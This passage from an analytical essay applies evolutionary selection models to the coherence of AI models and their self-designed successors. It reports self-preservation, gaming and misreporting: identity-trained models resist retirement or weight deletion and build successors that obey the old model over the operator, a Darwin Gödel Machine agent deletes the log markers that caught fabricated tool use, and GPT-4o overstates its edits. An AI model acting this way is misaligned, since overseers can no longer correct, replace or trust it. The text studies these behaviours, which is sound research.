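Competition could still raise coherence if buyers never noticed it. Breeders who select for one trait often change others that accompany it, and in 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold published a standard way to separate the two effects. For coherence (c) and capability (k), both measured in standard deviations, the selection differential for coherence is

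S_c = β_c + r β_k

Here β_c is the effect of coherence on success among equally capable models, β_k is the effect of capability on success among equally coherent models, and r is the correlation between the two traits. If buyers ignore coherence, β_c is zero and S_c is r times the selection differential for capability.

The firm data and the six-lineage example give a rough estimate of the selection differential for capability. If capability correlates with success at 0.45, the highest correlation between productivity and growth in the firm data, and three of six lineages found the next generation, the differential is 0.45 × 0.70, or 0.32 standard deviations. The correlation r between coherence and capability is harder to estimate, because coherence rises with capability on some tests and not on others. The highest correlation was 0.67, on the Quora questions. If leading developers' models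 vary a third as much in capability as the models in that study, the usual correction for a narrower range lowers r to about 0.29.

S_c is then 0.09, which is what a correlation of 0.13 between coherence and success would produce. The correlation would have to be 0.3 to match the effect of luck over four generations. With a heritability of 0.3, the expected gain in coherence over those generations would be 0.11 standard deviations, while luck would typically move the average by 0.24.

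But the breeder's equation can miss part of this effect. Suppose that successors keep 80% of their parent's advantage in capability and inherit coherence only through capability. The slope of offspring coherence on parent coherence would be 0.8 × 0.29², or about 0.07, and the breeder's equation would predict a gain of 0.006 per generation. The true gain would be 0.8 × 0.29 × 0.32, or about 0.07, because the successful lineages pass on the capability that produces coherence. This is the spurious response in Heywood's analysis. A regression that found almost no heritability for coherence would therefore not rule out selection by association.

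For this route to work, all of the following would have to be true:

- Buyers favour more capable models among those they actually choose between, and the developers of those models go on to have more influence on later ones.
- Within that narrow group, more capable models are more coherent, which was not true of the GPT-5.4 family on the ladder test.
- The link between the two traits survives changes in training.
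- Buyers don't also reward traits that reduce coherence.

The GPT-4o episodes make the last condition doubtful for consumer chatbots. Lande and Arnold's formula can include more traits, with a term for each. If agreeableness had a correlation of −0.3 with coherence and a direct effect on success of 0.2, its term would be −0.06, which would cancel two-thirds of the 0.09 gained through capability. Customers who use models for programming probably reward agreeableness less, because they can check whether the code works.

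Researchers could estimate these effects by regressing a model's usage on its coherence, capability, price and release date. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with 80% probability would take about 194 independent models. Fradkin's dataset contains 249 models, but many belong to the same few families, so they provide less information than 249 independent models would. Fewer models have coherence scores, with 23 tested by Mazeika and colleagues and 20 by Wang and colleagues. Usage is also only a partial measure of success, because a model contributes to later generations through the revenue it earns and the methods that other developers copy from it.

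## Models that design their successors

People have so far built each new model and decided which models to replace, but models now do part of this work. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, note that models generate training data for their successors, evaluate those successors and steer training runs. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when an AI system improves itself and the improved system makes the next improvement.

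Selection could be stronger when models design their successors. A model that writes its successor's code or training data could deliberately copy its own traits, which would raise heritability. It could also go through many rounds of selection quickly. In one experiment, a model wrote 101 successive versions of its own instructions, while a typical developer pretrains about one network a year.

### Harris's tree of designs

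Harris derived the Price equation as a step towards a model of this situation. He places every possible program on a branching tree. Program m proposes program n as its successor with probability Q(m → n), and people give m's successors an amount of computing f(m). If y(m) is the amount of m now running, the amount of n in the next generation is

Σ Q(m → n) f(m) y(m)

summed over all programs m. The computing allocation is the program's fitness. People control it, and might base it on how well the program does other jobs or on their own judgement of it. They don't control the probabilities, which depend only on what each program does when it runs. Harris chose a tree because redesign, unlike mutation in DNA, can change almost everything at once and practically never leads back to an earlier design.

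In biology, Ronald Fisher's theorem implies that average fitness never falls if offspring inherit their parents' fitness exactly. This follows from the Price equation with fitness as the trait. Average fitness then rises each generation by its variance divided by its mean, and a variance can't be negative. Redesigned successors may be very unlike their parents, so the equation's transmission term can outweigh this gain. In Harris's simplest example, each program proposes exactly one successor, so selection has no effect. Fitness then depends only on the sequence of designs and can even fall to zero. He finds it odd that a capable system would design worse successors, but a temporary drop in fitness could be necessary for a later gain.

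The *lineage exponent* determines a program's long-run success in the model. If Z(s) is the total amount of descendants that one unit of the program has after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows, which is roughly the line's average growth factor per generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line has three units and B's has one. After ten generations, A's line still has three and B's has 512. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2, so B's line takes over.

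Coherence could therefore spread among self-designing systems even if customers ignored it, as long as coherent systems design better successors. They plausibly do when an incoherent system would undo its own changes, but no one appears to have tested this.

### Locking is an assumption about inheritance

Harris does prove that fitness rises under one further condition, which he calls *η-locking*. Every program must propose a locked copy of itself with probability at least η. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more locked copies. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness converges to the highest fitness of any reachable program.

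The proof compares growth rates with a threshold slightly below the highest reachable fitness. Some locked line has fitness above the threshold, and that line grows by more than the threshold in every generation. Weaker programs grow more slowly, and strong unlocked programs lose at least a share η of their offspring to locked lines, so the strong locked lines take over the population.

A locked copy always has a heritability of 1. The theorem therefore assumes perfect heritability, which newly pretrained models seem to lack, since their successors probably keep only part of their advantage. It also requires the old design to keep competing. A developer could arrange this by storing a good model's weights and returning to them whenever a successor turned out worse, but developers usually withdraw old models.

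Harris proves a much weaker result under a weaker condition, that each program has only a probability η of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself. The long-run growth factor is then at least η times the highest reachable fitness, so η = 0.1 guarantees only a tenth of the maximum. Average fitness can oscillate indefinitely.

Even with locking, the theorem doesn't establish how quickly selection works. If a locked program is 10% fitter than everything else and starts with 1% of the population, it needs about 48 generations to reach half of it.

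When copying is inexact, selection may also favour robustness over quality. Harris illustrates this with a biological model in which random mutations scatter offspring around a peak of fitness. The population's long-run growth factor is the height of the peak multiplied by

(2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν)))^(d/2)

where d is the number of traits and ν is the variance of the mutations divided by the squared width of the peak. With two traits, a narrow peak of height 1 with ν = 1 gives 0.38, and a broad peak of height 0.6 with ν = 0.1 gives 0.44, so the lower peak wins. Harris warns that random mutation is a poor description of deliberate redesign. But retraining does have a random part, the seed, and a recipe that yields moderately coherent models every time could outlast one that occasionally yields a very coherent one.

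Harris also considers fitness as the sum of two independent contributions, one from real capability and one from deceiving the system's human evaluators. With locking and an upper limit on fitness, both contributions rise to their highest reachable values. The same proof would cover coherence if people gave extra computing to coherent systems regardless of their capability. If people rewarded the appearance of coherence, that appearance would rise, but not necessarily coherence itself. Harris suggests allocating computing by objective tests, which a system might still game but which would not specifically reward deceiving people.

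His model leaves out merging and partial reuse of earlier systems, as he acknowledges, so it can't represent developers who borrow from one another.

### Whether good parents have good descendants

Several research groups have built small lineages of self-modifying agents. A coding agent rewrites its own harness, the program around a language model that supplies its tools and instructions. In the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), the process starts with a single agent and works like this:

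1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. Have the parent add a feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. Test the new agent on coding tasks.
4. Add it to the archive and repeat.

The archive partly serves the same purpose as Harris's locked copies, because it keeps a good agent available as a parent after worse ones have followed it.

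Choosing parents by their scores makes sense only if high scorers have good descendants. One reason to expect this, given in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, is that modifying one's own code is itself a coding task. But the Huxley–Gödel Machine, published later in 2025 by a group at KAUST, a Saudi university, started from the observation that an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further improvement do not match, as *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises it. The Huxley system therefore rates an agent by the combined success of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants.

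This finding weakens the case that faster rounds would make selection on scores effective, because each round selects some agents that don't pass on their advantage. Judging agents by their descendants fixes the problem when each generation is quick to produce. For pretrained models, it would mean waiting a year or more for evidence from each generation.

A high score might also reflect the judge. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) chooses parents by having a judge compare agents in pairs and fitting a single scale to the results, much as researchers fit utilities to a model's choices. If the judge's comparisons contain cycles, the fitted scale doesn't show them, and the lineage evolves to do well on a ranking that the judge doesn't consistently hold.

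The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) comes closer to a study of inheritance, because it compares agents from different lineages on the same task to isolate which behaviours are heritable. Researchers could add a coherence test to any of these archives. The Darwin system ran for 80 iterations, which would give about the number of parent–offspring pairs needed to detect a regression slope of 0.3. The pairs would not be independent, though, because they all descend from one agent. If every agent ran on the same model, the regression would also show only how harness changes affect coherence.

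### When offspring inherit what their parents learned

Selection can only multiply variants that already exist. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculated how much this slows adaptation and how much time inherited learning saves. In their model, each individual takes one of two actions and has offspring only if that action suits the environment in that generation. A lineage does best in the long run by dividing its members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds. A lineage that always took the same action would die out the first time the other was needed.

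The environment then changes, and the best share of members taking the first action rises from 40% to 60%. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the new share. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth the population loses by deviating from this share, and count the generations until the loss falls to 1% of its initial size.

| Mechanism | What can change | Generations |
|---|---|---|
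| Darwinian | Only the lineages' shares of the population | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Also behaviour: the wrong lineage closes 10% of its gap in each generation, and its offspring inherit the gain | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Also search: the lineage tries a random change that closes up to half the gap, then learns as before | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, keeping the best of ten changes | 3.9 |

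In the Darwinian case, the right lineage has a growth advantage of only 0.081 per generation, so it takes about ln(10,000) / 0.081, or 114 generations, to go from rare to common. Because the model leaves out mutation, the population never adapts if no individual starts with the right behaviour. In the Lamarckian case, the wrong lineage improves by itself, so the starting share of the right lineage hardly matters. After t generations, the wrong lineage's remaining gap is 0.9ᵗ of the original. The loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to 1% of its original value when 0.9²ᵗ = 0.01, after about 22 generations.

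AI models have had three to six generations since GPT-4, so a process that takes four to six generations could matter for them, while one that takes 145 is too slow. In the terms of the Price equation, however, nearly all the speed comes from transmission bias. Lo and Zhao point out that selection weakens as the lineages become more alike, and that learning and search then determine the long-run rate. If AI models became coherent this way, competition between them would have contributed little. Lo and Zhao's model also assumes that learning moves towards the right behaviour, without explaining how a system would know which direction that is.

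### Faster movement towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao drop this last assumption in a second version, where an evaluator rewards closeness to a mistaken target. The lineage approaches that target at the same rate as it would have approached the right one, and trying more variants speeds this up. Its measured performance keeps improving, while its real loss settles above zero.

Only natural selection corrects the error, because it depends on actual reproduction, and the correction is slow when the error is small. Suppose a lineage's target is 55% when the correct one is 60%. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, the lineage comes close to 55% in about six generations, but selection needs about 450 generations to remove 99% of the resulting loss, even after the correct lineage has become common. Selection can't correct the error at all if no correct lineage survives.

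Self-modifying agents have already found a way to score well without doing what an evaluation is meant to test. Lo and Zhao cite a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine that achieved a perfect score by removing the log markers the evaluation used to detect fabricated tool use.

Coherence tests leave similar gaps. A system that designs its successor to form fewer preference cycles could succeed by making it more decisive, without improving its ranking of outcomes. A successor could also pass the simple tests, where models are already nearly perfect, and still contradict itself when it has to weigh privacy against speed. Customers might eventually notice, but their reactions would correspond to natural selection in the theoretical model and would be at least as slow.

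### What a model chooses to pass on

If AI systems configure their successors, which traits spread will depend partly on what those systems choose to preserve. Hao and Ho studied this by changing what a model takes "I" to mean. They fine-tuned five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five ideas of the self: the model's weights, the running process, the lineage of checkpoints and successors, its goal, and its preferences. The dialogues described what the model is and when it would end, but contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

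Models trained to identify with their lineage refused a maintainer's proposal to retire the whole series 27 percentage points more often than the untrained models did, but they refused proposals to change anything else about them 17 to 35 points less often.

Hao and Ho then told each model that it had developed a more capable successor and would itself retire. The model could make the successor a continuation of itself, make it an independent system that put the old model's instructions before the operator's, or have it follow the operator. In a separate scenario, the model could increase the share of the successor's training data that taught one idea of the self. The table gives the percentage of answers.

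| Model identifies with | Continuation | Obeys old model first | Follows operator | Increased its own idea's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (untrained) | 4 | 0 | 96 | not applicable |
| Lineage | 48 | 8 | 43 | 88 |
| Goal | 44 | 10 | 46 | 77 |
| Preferences | 43 | 17 | 41 | 67 |
| Weights | 11 | 4 | 85 | 77 |
| Running process | 10 | 4 | 86 | 69 |

A small amount of text about identity turned about half the answers away from the operator whenever the successor could count as the same self. The same kind of text could enter a model's training through a written specification. Hao and Ho observe that the published specifications from OpenAI and Anthropic leave open what the model's "I" refers to.

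The models that identified with their preferences are the most relevant to inheritance. In a third scenario, they gave the successor their own preferences in 96% of answers. But models without the special training did so in 98%, so the tendency doesn't depend on that training.

A model that chooses to pass on its preferences may not succeed. In distillation experiments, a student model may close anywhere from none to most of the gap between it and its teacher, depending on the trait and the student. Even perfect copying would not make successors more coherent, because it would also copy any circular preferences.

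The study does contain weak evidence of coherence. Models that identified with their weights usually refused to let a maintainer delete those weights. Yet they accepted being shut down in 74% of answers if an identical copy would carry on, and in only 18% if an unrelated model would. Both reactions follow from one rule, that the weights should continue to exist somewhere. The training text never described such choices, so a few statements about identity seem to have made the models' answers consistent across several situations, though only on this one subject.

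All of these were answers to hypothetical questions, and no model had real control over a successor. Hao and Ho trained each variant with a single random seed.

### Stated values over many rounds of editing

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models make real changes to themselves, but only to their system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tried it out in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Stroganov ran each model nine times, with instructions to improve itself, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked. Most runs had a limit of 20 rounds, but one GPT-4o run continued to 101.

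Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most of each model's runs, usually from the first prompt on, and persisted even through the 101 rounds. No model wrote a prompt that favoured deception or power-seeking. The wording was less stable. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of four groups of value words (for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) disappeared, sometimes because the model shortened its prompt; one Claude Sonnet 4.5 run ended with an eight-word prompt.

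This stability is weak evidence that each prompt inherited its values from the one before, because the weights never changed and could have supplied the same values at every step. Stroganov also asked the models about their values without any editing. For each of the five models still available, the final prompts were closer to that model's own answers than to any other model's. The prompts therefore behave as if the weights keep returning them to the same values. A system that retrained its successor's weights would not have this fixed source of values.

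Stroganov also tested whether the edits changed behaviour. He took questions that the models had used to try out their prompts, generated new answers under the old and new prompts, and had the same model judge them blind. He counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers.

| Model | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
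| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Across all 76 comparisons, the new prompt won 18 and the old one 16. Most of the Claude models' wins came from the first edit, which replaced an empty prompt. GPT-4o kept rewriting its prompt with no detectable effect on its answers, although it described the changes in its notes as significant improvements. GPT-5.1 kept its stated values, yet its edits made its answers worse more often than better, so stable wording in a prompt does not show whether behaviour has stayed the same, improved or got worse.

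These lineages went through many rounds with almost perfect copying, since a prompt passes from one version to the next as text. But they had no reliable way to tell better versions from worse ones, because each model judged a new version on a single conversation per test. Stroganov searched 631 of the models' notes on their improvement runs and found none that considered whether a difference between two versions might be chance. When most choices depend on noise, the selection differential for real quality is close to zero, and more rounds produce almost no improvement.
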